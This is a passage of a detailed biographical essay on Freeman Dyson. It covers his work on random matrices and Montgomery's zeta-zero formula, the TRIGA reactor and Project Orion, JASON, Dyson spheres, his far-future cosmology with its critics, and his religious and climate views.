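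Dyson had not invented a way to calculate, as each of the three winners had, but he had shown that their methods gave the same answers and that those answers stayed finite at every order, which none of them had proved. Other prizes recognised this. The Royal Society gave him its Hughes Medal in 1968 for fundamental work in theoretical physics, "especially on quantum electrodynamics", and he shared the 1981 Wolf Prize for work on the quantum theory of fields. He also received the Heineman Prize in 1965, the Lorentz Medal in 1966, the Max Planck Medal in 1969 and the Henri Poincaré Prize in 2012.

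## Random matrices, reactors and the Orion spaceship, from 1953

After Dyson gave up work on the strong force, the physicist Charles Kittel interested him in ferromagnetism, the alignment of the tiny atomic magnets, or spins, in a material such as iron. This was in the mid-1950s. Near absolute zero, disturbances travel through the aligned spins as waves, and each wave slightly weakens the magnet. Theorists disagreed about how much these spin waves disturb one another, and in 1956 Dyson showed that they hardly do. In an ideal magnet, the loss of magnetism grows at first as the temperature to the power 3/2, and interactions between the waves add only a much smaller term proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. Press and Finkbeiner credit this work with permanently raising the standard of rigour in the physics of solids.

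### Random matrices and nuclear energy levels

A heavy nucleus such as uranium absorbs slow neutrons far more readily at certain sharp energies, which correspond to its energy levels. In principle these levels are the eigenvalues of a huge matrix that describes all the forces among more than two hundred protons and neutrons, but nobody could write that matrix down. According to *A computational history of prime numbers and Riemann zeros* (2018), Eugene Wigner proposed in 1951 that physicists use random matrices instead. These can predict how the gaps between neighbouring levels are distributed, though not the individual levels.

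The smallest example already shows the main effect. Take a matrix with two random numbers *a* and *d* on the diagonal and a third, *b*, in both other corners:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ b & d\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\sqrt{(a-d)^2+4b^2}$$

Here *s* is the gap between the two eigenvalues. It vanishes only if *a* equals *d* and *b* is zero as well, which is a double coincidence. If *a* − *d* and 2*b* are the coordinates of a point on a plane, *s* is the distance of that point from the origin. The matrices with a gap smaller than *s* fill a disc whose area grows as *s*², so a gap below half a given small size is four times rarer, not twice. Physicists call this level repulsion. If the entries follow suitable bell curves and the average gap is 1, the gaps have the distribution

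$$p(s)=\frac{\pi}{2}\,s\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}$$

which is also a good approximation for large matrices. It puts 0.8% of gaps below a tenth of the average. If the levels fell independently of one another, the figure would be 9.5%.

When *b* is a complex number, its real and imaginary parts must both vanish, along with *a* − *d*. Because three quantities must vanish instead of two, the repulsion is stronger, and the probability density for small gaps grows as *s*² instead of *s*. In 1962 Dyson sorted random matrices into three classes according to how the physical system behaves when time is reversed. The classes use real numbers, complex numbers, and quaternions, which are a four-part extension of complex numbers. He also let the entries of a matrix change randomly over time, and found that its eigenvalues move randomly along a line while repelling each other with a force inversely proportional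 to their distance.

Press and Finkbeiner write that the nuclear application never gained much traction. Firk and Miller (2009), in *Nuclei, Primes and the Random Matrix Connection*, call it a remarkable success. The two judgements are compatible, because the theory describes the spacing of nuclear levels well but gives almost no information about any particular nucleus.

### Montgomery's formula

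The theory's second application came from number theory. The Riemann zeta function is the sum of 1/*n*ˢ over all positive whole numbers *n*, extended to complex values of *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* where it equals zero, determine how far the count of primes differs from a smooth estimate. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all these zeros, apart from some easily found exceptions, lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The mathematician Hugh Montgomery assumed the hypothesis and asked how the zeros are spaced along the line.

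In early April 1972, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *From Prime Numbers to Nuclear Physics and Beyond* relates, Montgomery called at the Institute to show his result to the number theorist Atle Selberg. At tea another number theorist, Sarvadaman Chowla, offered to introduce him to Dyson. Montgomery declined several times, and Chowla dragged him across the room. In Montgomery's recollection, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Dyson and Montgomery's fortuitous meeting over tea*, he mentioned his formula and Dyson recognised it:

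$$1-\left(\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}\right)^2$$

This is the density of other zeros at a distance *u* from a given zero, scaled so that the average spacing is 1. It is about 0.03 at a tenth of the average spacing, 0.59 at half and 1 at the full spacing. For small *u* it grows as *u*², as it does for complex random matrices, and Dyson knew that the whole curve was the same for both.

*Universality for mathematical and physical systems* has a more dramatic version, in which Dyson writes down the formula before Montgomery can describe his result and asks, "And did you get this?" Montgomery's version is more likely, since he was there and had no reason to make his own part less impressive. Whichever version is correct, Montgomery's 1973 paper credits Dyson with pointing out that the eigenvalues "have precisely the same pair correlation", in a passage reproduced in *Combinatorial Structures in Random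 Matrix Theory Predictions for L-Functions* (2018).

Montgomery proved only part of his formula, but the numerical support for it is strong. Andrew Odlyzko computed 200 million zeros of the zeta function near the 10²³rd zero, and their spacings agree with the formula to within about 0.002. The full formula was still a conjecture in November 2025, when *Variations of the Hardy Z-Function and the Montgomery Pair Correlation Conjecture* (2025) reviewed the attempts to explain it. One difficulty is that the matrix results come from averaging over random matrices, while the zeta function contains nothing random.

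The match also revived George Pólya's old idea that the zeros are the eigenvalues of some unknown operator, an infinite counterpart of a matrix. Such an operator would force the zeros onto the line. Press and Finkbeiner thought in 2021 that Dyson's work might yet help lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, produced a proof on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked every step. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about function fields, combined with long chains of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where the zeros lie, not how they are spaced,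 so proving it does not by itself settle Montgomery's conjecture.

### The stability of matter

In 1967 Dyson and Andrew Lenard gave the first rigorous proof that the electrical attraction holding ordinary matter together cannot also make it collapse. They showed that the energy needed to separate all the particles in a lump of matter grows no faster than the number of particles. The proof depends on the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from occupying the same state. Dyson showed separately that without the principle the energy could grow at least as fast as the number of particles to the power 7/5. Joining two equal lumps would then release about a third of their combined binding energy, and any two stones placed together would explode. The constant in the Dyson–Lenard bound was too large by a factor of roughly 10¹⁴. Elliott Lieb and Walter Thirring found a shorter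 proof with a realistic constant in 1975.

### The TRIGA reactor

Dyson's first engineering job began in the summer of 1956. Frederic de Hoffmann, whom he knew from Cornell, had started General Atomic in San Diego and wanted a reactor that could not blow up or melt down and that hospitals and universities could run without nuclear specialists. Dyson knew nothing about reactors when he joined a small group, led in practice by the bomb designer Edward Teller, that met in a red schoolhouse. Press and Finkbeiner report that he and Teller "fought like cats" over the design and that Dyson prevailed.

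In a steady chain reaction, the neutrons from each fission cause one further fission on average. These neutrons start out fast, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235, so reactors use light atoms, often the hydrogen in water, to slow them down. In a reactor with all its hydrogen in the cooling water, a surge of power heats the fuel before the water. The designers of TRIGA (Training, Research, Isotopes, General Atomic) put much of the hydrogen in the fuel, a mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride.

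When this fuel heats up, the hydrogen in it heats up immediately. The vibrating hydrogen atoms then give energy back to passing neutrons instead of only taking it away. The neutrons speed up, so they are less likely to cause fission and more likely to escape from the fuel into the water. Neutrons at 300 °C move about 1.4 times as fast as neutrons at 20 °C, and their chance of splitting a uranium-235 nucleus falls roughly in inverse proportion to their speed. The reaction dies down before an operator or a motor could act. Dyson worked on the theory of this "warm neutron effect" in an unpublished company paper dated 7 September 1956.

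At a public demonstration three years later, a TRIGA's power shot up and dropped back to a steady level within milliseconds, without anyone intervening. Press and Finkbeiner count 66 TRIGAs built in 24 countries, which makes the TRIGA the most widely used research reactor in the world.

### How Orion would have worked

Dyson (1965), in *Death of a Project*, traced the idea of nuclear pulse propulsion, in which repeated bomb explosions drive a spaceship, to Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, who described it at Los Alamos in 1955. Ted Taylor, who had designed small nuclear weapons there, turned it into a serious project at General Atomic in the spring of 1958, a few months after the first Sputnik. Dyson took a year's leave from the Institute to join him.

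1. The ship throws a small nuclear bomb out behind it, along with some inert material, the propellant.
2. The bomb explodes at a distance and turns the propellant into a fast, extremely hot cloud.
3. Part of the cloud hits a flat "pusher plate" at the back of the ship and drives it forward. The contact is so brief that the heat damages only the surface of the plate.
4. Shock absorbers between the plate and the rest of the ship spread the blow into a push that the crew can stand. The plate then returns to its place for the next bomb.

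The advantage lies in the temperature. As Physics Today's *Project Orion* explains, a bomb heats its propellant far beyond anything a chemical reaction can reach, so the propellant moves much faster. A normal rocket engine has to contain its hot gas continuously and would melt. The rocket equation shows why the speed matters:

$$\frac{m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{end}}}=e^{\Delta v/V}$$

Here Δ*v* is the total change of velocity the journey requires and *V* is the exhaust speed. Each increase of *V* in Δ*v* multiplies the required starting mass by *e*, about 2.7. Dyson gave upper limits for *V* of about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and 8 for rockets that heat their gas in a reactor. He gave no figure for Orion in the article, so the exhaust speed of 20 kilometres per second used below is an assumption. The journey also has a Δ*v* of 20 kilometres per second, which is plausible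 for a fast trip from Earth orbit to Mars and back.

| Propulsion | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Starting mass per tonne at the end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4 | 148 |
| Reactor-heated gas | 8 | 12 |
| Orion | 20 (assumed) | 2.7 |

If Orion's exhaust speed were only 10 kilometres per second, the last figure would be 7.4, still a twentieth of the chemical one.

General Atomic worked out detailed designs for ships that would carry eight men and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. Saturn rockets would lift them into space and account for more than half of the estimated cost. In the first, bolder plans, the ship would take off from the ground under its own bombs, and the group's motto was "Saturn by 1970", meaning the planet. Press and Finkbeiner write that Orion could on paper reach Mars, even Saturn, in weeks. This is believable for Mars, but Saturn is never closer than about 1.2 billion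 kilometres, and covering that in ten weeks takes an average speed of about 200 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 20 kilometres per second, the ship's starting mass would be some 22,000 times its final mass, even without stopping at Saturn.

Dyson worked on radiation and fluid flow, including whether the shock wave rebounding from the plate would become unstable. In November 1959 the team flew a model about a metre across, which rose some tens of metres on a series of chemical explosive charges. The flight showed that a string of explosions could push a craft upwards steadily, but it could not test how a plate would withstand nuclear heat. Nobody ever tested the full system. The project cost $10 million over seven years. Dyson wrote in 1965 that nobody had seriously challenged its technical findings, but the basic facts had been secret until October 1964, so very few outsiders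 had been able to.

### Fallout and cancellation

A launch from the ground would have taken a few hundred kilotons of explosions in the atmosphere, at a few kilotons per bomb. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were exploding many megatons in tests, and Dyson calculated that Orion would raise the total fallout by only 1%. The group also studied how many people each kiloton of fallout would kill. Dyson told Web of Stories that they took this "very seriously" and judged the hazard to be very small compared with coal mining or traffic accidents. They considered it acceptable but already saw that it would be the main obstacle. The 1% comparison made Orion look harmless only while the superpowers kept testing. Lifting the ship on Saturn rockets would have avoided most of the problem.

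Dyson recalled in Web of Stories' *Project Orion* that by the time he went back to Princeton, the group had lost its enthusiasm and its members no longer expected to fly to Mars themselves. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, dropped the project in 1960. The Air Force took it over but could legally support only work with a direct military purpose, so each year its officials had to justify a ship for exploring the planets as a weapon. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, refused to let the project grow. NASA paid for a small study in 1963. The Air Force then said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and NASA declined in December 1964. A chronology by Answers 2000, a private website, dates the project's formal end to 30 June 1965.

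In *Death of a Project*, Dyson held four groups responsible for the end of Orion. McNamara's officials thought it was another Air Force extravagance. The heads of NASA at first wanted nothing to do with a secret military project, and later feared that the public would picture a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida". Supporters of a nuclear test ban treaty were trying to keep the arms race out of space. Scientists as a whole regarded propulsion as a job for engineers and preferred to spend money on instruments. Dyson conceded that each group had good reasons, but called Orion's end the first time in modern history that politics had suppressed a major expansion of technology. He later withdrew that claim.

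Press and Finkbeiner put more weight on the treaty, calling the move towards a test ban "ultimately fatal". Dyson's account explains the timing better, because ARPA had pulled out three years before the treaty and NASA began paying for its study the same year the treaty was made. But the treaty banned nuclear explosions in space as well as in the atmosphere, so even a well-funded Orion could not have flown unless the treaty was changed.

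### Changing sides on the test ban

Dyson at first defended Orion by opposing a nuclear test ban. In 1960 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that new kinds of bomb without a fission trigger were within reach, and that a country that stopped testing could not be sure its rivals had stopped too. He later described the article as a diatribe.

Dyson spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he looked at how the number of tests was growing. Each round of tests raised questions that took twice as many bombs to answer, so the tests would "just multiply forever". He told Retro Report, a maker of news documentaries, that he was converted in a single moment, "like St. Paul". Press and Finkbeiner say he took several years to change his mind. Both accounts can be true if his doubts built up slowly and the calculation settled them. In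 1963 he testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty, knowing that it "meant death to Orion".

In his 1965 article, Dyson named the agency he had worked for among the treaty supporters he held responsible for killing Orion, but he did not mention that he had testified for the treaty himself. The treaty only partly met the concern that had converted him, because it allowed underground tests, which both superpowers continued for decades.

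### JASON

The agency did not need him for further summers, so Dyson accepted an invitation from the physicist Marvin Goldberger to join JASON, a new group of mostly academic scientists who spent their summers answering technical questions for the US government, mainly the Defense Department. He said that he needed the money, wanted practical problems and found Princeton empty in summer. Press and Finkbeiner doubt that these were his only reasons, since he went back for five to seven weeks most summers for fifty years. His time at Bomber Command had convinced him that scientists had a duty to talk to the military. He particularly enjoyed refuting bad proposals, such as detecting submarines by the neutrinos they emit or using gravitational waves as a weapon.

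Dyson stayed in JASON through the Vietnam War, unlike some of his colleagues, but tried to avoid direct war work. He made an exception when some officials began to talk of using tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons against North Vietnam. Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two others found the idea terrifying and wrote an unsolicited study of it. They argued on military grounds that troops scattered through forest made poor targets, while the large American bases would make very good ones if the other side obtained nuclear weapons and replied in kind. The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam. There is no clear evidence that the study directly influenced this, but Dyson was glad to have done it.

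His JASON work on adaptive optics had a much clearer effect. In the 1970s and 1980s he devised an efficient way to calculate how a flexible mirror should change shape to cancel atmospheric blurring, a technique the largest telescopes now use.

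## Books, religion and the far future of life

Dyson wrote little for general readers before the 1970s. Press and Finkbeiner find his early articles on arms control narrow, pompous and preachy, rather like Oppenheimer's. His first book, *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), was nothing like them. It tells the story of his career largely through the people he had known, and it made him famous as an essayist. He had written to his parents and sister in the same style for decades, but few people outside the family knew this until he published the letters in 2018.

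His main later books cover very different subjects:

- In *Weapons and Hope* (1984), Dyson argued that soldiers and peace campaigners talk past each other, and that countries should replace nuclear deterrence with non-nuclear defence.
- *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) grew out of his Gifford Lectures in Scotland. Its theme is that diversity is life's great gift to the Earth and perhaps one day to the universe.
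- *Imagined Worlds* (1997) uses history and science fiction to argue that technologies driven by ideology tend to fail.
- In *The Sun, the Genome, and the Internet* (1999), he argued that solar power, genetic engineering and the internet could together bring wealth to poor villages.
- *Maker of Patterns* (2018) tells his life through the letters, so it has the advantage of not relying on an old man's memory.

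Many of Dyson's essays are about rebels and amateurs who defied experts. Press and Finkbeiner link this to the cancellation of Orion, after which he regarded committees and consensus as enemies of progress. He also imagined ways for life to spread through space, including trees that grow on comets, warm-blooded potatoes for Mars, and robotic butterflies with solar sails for wings.

### Dyson spheres

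Dyson published his best-known idea about life in space in 1960, before any of his books. In a short paper in *Science*, he proposed that astronomers look for other civilizations by their waste heat. A civilization whose energy use kept growing would eventually need most of its star's light, which it could capture by surrounding the star with a swarm of structures, now called a Dyson sphere. However the inhabitants used this energy, the structures would have to radiate the same amount as heat or keep getting hotter. The outside of a complete sphere at twice the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun would settle at about 280 K, just above the freezing point of water, and shine most strongly in the infrared, at around 10 micrometres. Astronomers could therefore detect a civilization even if it had no wish to send signals.

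Olaf Stapledon had already described stars surrounded by light traps in his novel *Star Maker* (1937), and Dyson credited him with the idea. Dyson added that such structures would give off waste heat, which astronomers could measure. He later called the proposal a joke, but his reasoning about heat is sound, and astronomers have taken it seriously.

Dust around a star, or a dusty galaxy behind it, can produce the same excess of infrared. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala, searched data on about five million stars within 1,000 light years. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars, and later added three more. The infrared measurements came from the WISE satellite, whose images at these wavelengths blur together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart.

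Radio observations soon traced the excess of one candidate to a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other nine against older images. They found strong evidence of contamination in two and weaker signs in five, but nothing suspicious about candidates D and I. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star that accounts for its excess. Candidate I is now the only one of the ten with no sign of a background galaxy, but D also showed none until Webb observed it.

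### Time Without End

In 1977 Steven Weinberg ended a popular book on the Big Bang by remarking that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless". Dyson disagreed, and in lectures at New York University in the autumn of 1978 he tried to show that life could last for ever. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) considered a universe whose expansion slows but never stops, and assumed that protons never decay. The last stars go out after about 10¹⁴ years, and after 10⁶⁵ years even rocks flow like liquids, but matter of some kind remains. Living things would have to survive for an infinite time on a finite store of energy.

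His solution depends on two assumptions about life. The first is that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its material. If consciousness requires flesh and blood, it also requires warmth, and the energy to provide that warmth runs out. If only the structure matters, life can move into something better suited to the cold, such as the intelligent cloud of dust in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

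Dyson called the second assumption the biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone copies a creature exactly, except that every energy in it is multiplied by a factor λ, and puts the copy in surroundings with λ times the temperature. In quantum mechanics, the energies of a system set the rate at which it changes, so with λ equal to one half, the copy should have the same experiences at half the speed. A snake does not behave like this when it gets cold, because its energy levels stay the same. The hypothesis applies only to creatures redesigned for each temperature, and Dyson admitted that no experiment could test it.

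It follows that the amount of experience a creature has, its subjective time *u*, depends on its temperature θ as well as on the clock:

$$u(t)=f\int_0^t\theta(t')\,dt'$$

Dyson set *f* at 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that one unit of *u*, which he called a "moment of consciousness", is a second of human life at about 300 K. Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, *Q*, which he put at about 10²³ bits for one person and 10³³ for the human species. The energy used per moment and the number of moments per second are both proportional to the temperature θ, so the power a creature needs is proportional to θ². At half the temperature, it thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, using half as much energy per moment.

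A creature that is always awake cannot keep cooling forever, because it has to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson proved that the most heat a given number of electrons can radiate falls as θ³, the cube of the temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat produced to a quarter and the heat that can escape to an eighth, so below a certain temperature the creature must overheat. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, that temperature is about 10⁻²¹ K. This minimum temperature sets a minimum rate of energy use, so any finite store of energy would eventually run out.

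Dyson's way out was hibernation. If life is active for only a fraction *g* of the time but radiates heat all the time, its average heat production is proportional to *g*θ². If *g* falls in step with θ, this becomes θ³, and the radiator can keep up for ever. Let both fall as *t*^(−α). Then

$$u\propto\int g\,\theta\,dt\propto\int t^{-2\alpha}\,dt,\qquad E\propto\int g\,\theta^2\,dt\propto\int t^{-3\alpha}\,dt$$

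where *E* is the total energy used. An integral of *t*^(−*p*) out to infinite time is finite only if *p* is greater than 1. Subjective time therefore grows without limit if α is at most 1/2, and the energy stays finite if α is greater than 1/3. Dyson gave the range as 1/3 < α < 1/2. He could have included 1/2 itself, where subjective time still grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of *t*.

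He chose α = 3/8 as an example. The table applies his formulas to a society that starts at 300 K today. It shows experience relative to what people would have if they lived at 300 K, without hibernating, for a period equal to the universe's present age.

| Age of the universe (present = 1) | Temperature | Fraction of time active | Experience since today | Share of all energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
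| 1 | 300 K | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 256 | 37.5 K | 1/8 | 12 | 50% |
| 65,536 | 4.7 K | 1/64 | 60 | 75% |
| 16.8 million | 0.6 K | 1/512 | 252 | 87.5% |

The values in the last column never reach 100%, while those in the column before it have no upper limit. A society as complex as humanity would need no more energy to last forever than the Sun gives off in several hours.

Dyson wanted his immortals to gain new experiences without having to forget their past. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity. But a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, can store more information as people measure it to more decimal places, and he calculated that the number of available digits would grow as the logarithm of time. He also calculated that distant societies could exchange an unlimited amount of information by radio using a finite supply of energy. He had no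 design for any of this, and said he did not know what would serve as nerves, muscles or a brain at such low temperatures.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) accepted the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument and still concluded that life could not last forever. They agreed with Dyson that any civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy, and argued that this holds however the universe expands.

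Their simplest objection is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and if it works like a living thing, it also has a minimum operating temperature. It must eventually break down, and nobody will be awake to repair it. They also doubted Dyson's formula for radiating heat, which fails once the wavelength of the radiation is much larger than the object emitting it.

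Krauss and Starkman's most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has a lowest energy state and a gap between that state and the next. Every computation that gives off heat leaves the system in a lower state than before, so it can perform only a finite number of them. Computers can in principle avoid giving off heat by working very slowly and reversibly, but erasing a memory always uses energy, and a civilization with finite memory must keep erasing to think anything new. Otherwise it can only reshuffle the same data forever, which Krauss and Starkman did not count as life.

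### Analog and digital life

Dyson enjoyed being contradicted, and spent the next two years arguing with both men by e-mail. An early version of his answer appears in a talk abstract, NASA Goddard's *Life in the Universe*, and the full version in Dyson (2001), *Is Life Analog or Digital?* He defined a physical system as alive if it can take in information, store it, process it and use it to direct what it does. Digital life processes information in discrete states, as a mind copied into a computer would. Analog life uses continuously varying quantities, such as the positions and movements of the grains in Hoyle's cloud.

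Dyson accepted the energy-gap argument for digital life and for anything that keeps its information in devices of fixed size, but he denied that it applies to the cloud, which has to expand as it cools. If the cloud's width is *L*, the space available to each grain grows as *L*³. The temperature falls as 1/*L*, which reduces each grain's available range of momentum by a factor of *L*^(3/2). The number of quantum states per grain is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows as *L*^(3/2), and the cloud never runs out of lower states to move into.

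This was a substantial concession, because in 1979 Dyson had listed a sentient computer as a form that life might take in the far future, and he now accepted that a digital one could not live for ever. His argument for eternal life now held only for a kind of life that has no working example. Krauss told the *New York Times* that nobody knows whether such a creature can exist, though in Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe* he allowed that eternal life would be possible if the lumps of energy could always be kept small enough. Dyson's 2001 article also did not address the alarm clocks.

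### Accelerating expansion and dark energy

The worst problem for Dyson's scheme is that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as two teams reported in 1998. Physicists call whatever drives this acceleration dark energy. The simplest candidate is Einstein's cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands. It would surround every observer with a horizon that gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature, roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Nothing could cool below that without using energy for refrigeration, so hibernation would eventually stop working. On the schedule in the table, life would reach this limit after about 10⁹⁶ years.

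Overbye (2002), in the *New York Times* article *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, reported that Dyson accepted this gloomy view of an accelerating universe and still disputed only the case without acceleration. An analog cloud has no advantage in an accelerating universe, because it cannot cool below the horizon's temperature either. Dyson added that the observations might be wrong, and that future people might move galaxies closer together to stop them disappearing.

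Freese and Kinney (2002), however, showed in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that acceleration alone is not fatal. Life's fate depends on *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has *w* = −1 exactly. If *w* is constant but even slightly greater than −1, the horizon grows and its temperature falls as 1/*t*, faster than Dyson's scheme needs. Freese and Kinney also thought that a growing horizon would supply ever lower energy states and so answer Krauss and Starkman's quantum argument, though they called this speculative. They concluded that a civilization in such a universe could think for ever but, because it could reach only a finite amount of matter, could store only a finite number of memories.

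Astronomers now have some evidence that *w* is changing. According to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), the evidence was strongest in 2025, when a combination of galaxy positions from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a supernova survey and the microwave background differed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 standard deviations. The evidence has since weakened. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reports that two of the three main supernova samples now give a difference of less than 3 standard deviations when combined with the other data. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) finds a difference of 2.7 standard deviations without any supernovae. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* still calls the evidence convincing, but *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) more accurately calls it intriguing and not yet conclusive.

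Even a firm result would not settle Dyson's question, because the formula researchers usually fit to the data is a convenient description of the past few billion years and cannot be used to predict the next 10⁹⁶ years. The formula is *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. The fits favour a negative *w*ₐ, and because *a* grows without limit, *w* would go to infinity in the far future.

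### Machines that think

Dyson's few statements on thinking machines became more sceptical over time. In 1979 he wrote that nobody yet knew whether sentient computers were possible, but he assumed for his calculation that they were. In 2001 he wrote that if brains are partly analog, copying a mind into a digital computer might lose "our finer feelings and qualities", and that he had no wish to try it. In the abstract of a Dublin lecture of 19 May 2014, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he wrote that brains are probably analog.

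In 2015 the online forum Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Dyson (2015) replied in *I Could Be Wrong* that he did not believe such machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant.

### A theology of mind

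Dyson described himself as "loosely attached to Christian beliefs by birth and habit". His mother had taught him to believe in a world soul that gives the universe unity and purpose. As a physicist he came to think that mind exists at three levels. The lowest is the atom. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probability of what an atom will do, and Dyson took this to mean that atoms have a primitive form of mind, since he defined mind as the capacity to make choices. Human minds are at the middle level, and the mind of the universe as a whole, which he somewhat reluctantly called God, is at the top. He thought that atoms, humans and God "may have minds that differ in degree but not in kind".

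The first step is weak because an atom's unpredictable behaviour doesn't show that it makes choices. The fall of a fair die is unpredictable too. Dyson presented all this as his personal theology, not as physics, but he drew practical conclusions from it. Press and Finkbeiner report that he did not believe nuclear war could wipe out humanity, because he thought the universe had shown its goodness by producing observers and could be relied on to let them continue. The existence of observers is not reassuring, since nobody could notice a universe without them.

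Dyson won the Templeton Prize for Progress in Religion in 2000. In his acceptance speech he compared science and religion to two windows on the same universe, each giving a true but incomplete view, and objected to people on either side who claimed that their window showed everything. He cared more about religion as a way of life than about doctrine. His practical argument was mostly about inequality. He feared that technology left to the market would mainly produce toys for the rich, and wanted religious and scientific people to work together to direct it towards the needs of the poor.

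### Climate change

Dyson first worked on climate with JASON in the mid-1970s, when computer climate models were crude. He thought they were too crude to mean anything, and Press and Finkbeiner agree that this was probably true of some of the earliest. He accepted that carbon dioxide was increasing and that it warms the Earth. His scientific complaint was that the models left out or badly represented much of what matters, especially the behaviour of soil and vegetation. The models improved greatly over the next thirty years, but in 2005 he still wrote of "enormous gaps in our knowledge".

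His dissent was also philosophical. He asked why people were so sure that a warmer planet with more carbon dioxide would be worse, when it might eventually be more fertile. He also rejected what he saw as an environmentalist religion in which any human change to nature is wrong. Humans, he wrote, have "the right and the duty to reconstruct nature" so that both they and the biosphere can prosper.

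In 2009 Dyson accused the NASA climate scientist James Hansen of exaggerating the dangers of global warming. Hansen replied in the *New York Times Magazine* that anyone entering a subject with such serious consequences should do his homework first, and that Dyson plainly had not. Dyson largely conceded the point that year, telling *Yale Environment 360* that he did not know much about the technical facts and objected mainly to how climate scientists treated their critics. This admission greatly weakens his scientific complaint. It also weakens his philosophical one, because whether a warmer Earth would be better for people depends on technical facts such as how much seas rise and harvests change.

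Press and Finkbeiner, who disagree with Dyson about climate, write that he accused his critics of dogmatism but "was dogmatic himself", and that he took some glee in being a heretic. They also connect his views on climate with his theology. If the universe has a purpose and human minds are part of it, remaking the Earth's climate might be part of the plan, and the Earth would in any case be only one of millions of living worlds once people had spread through space. In their view, Dyson thought global warming "too small a problem to get so worked up about".
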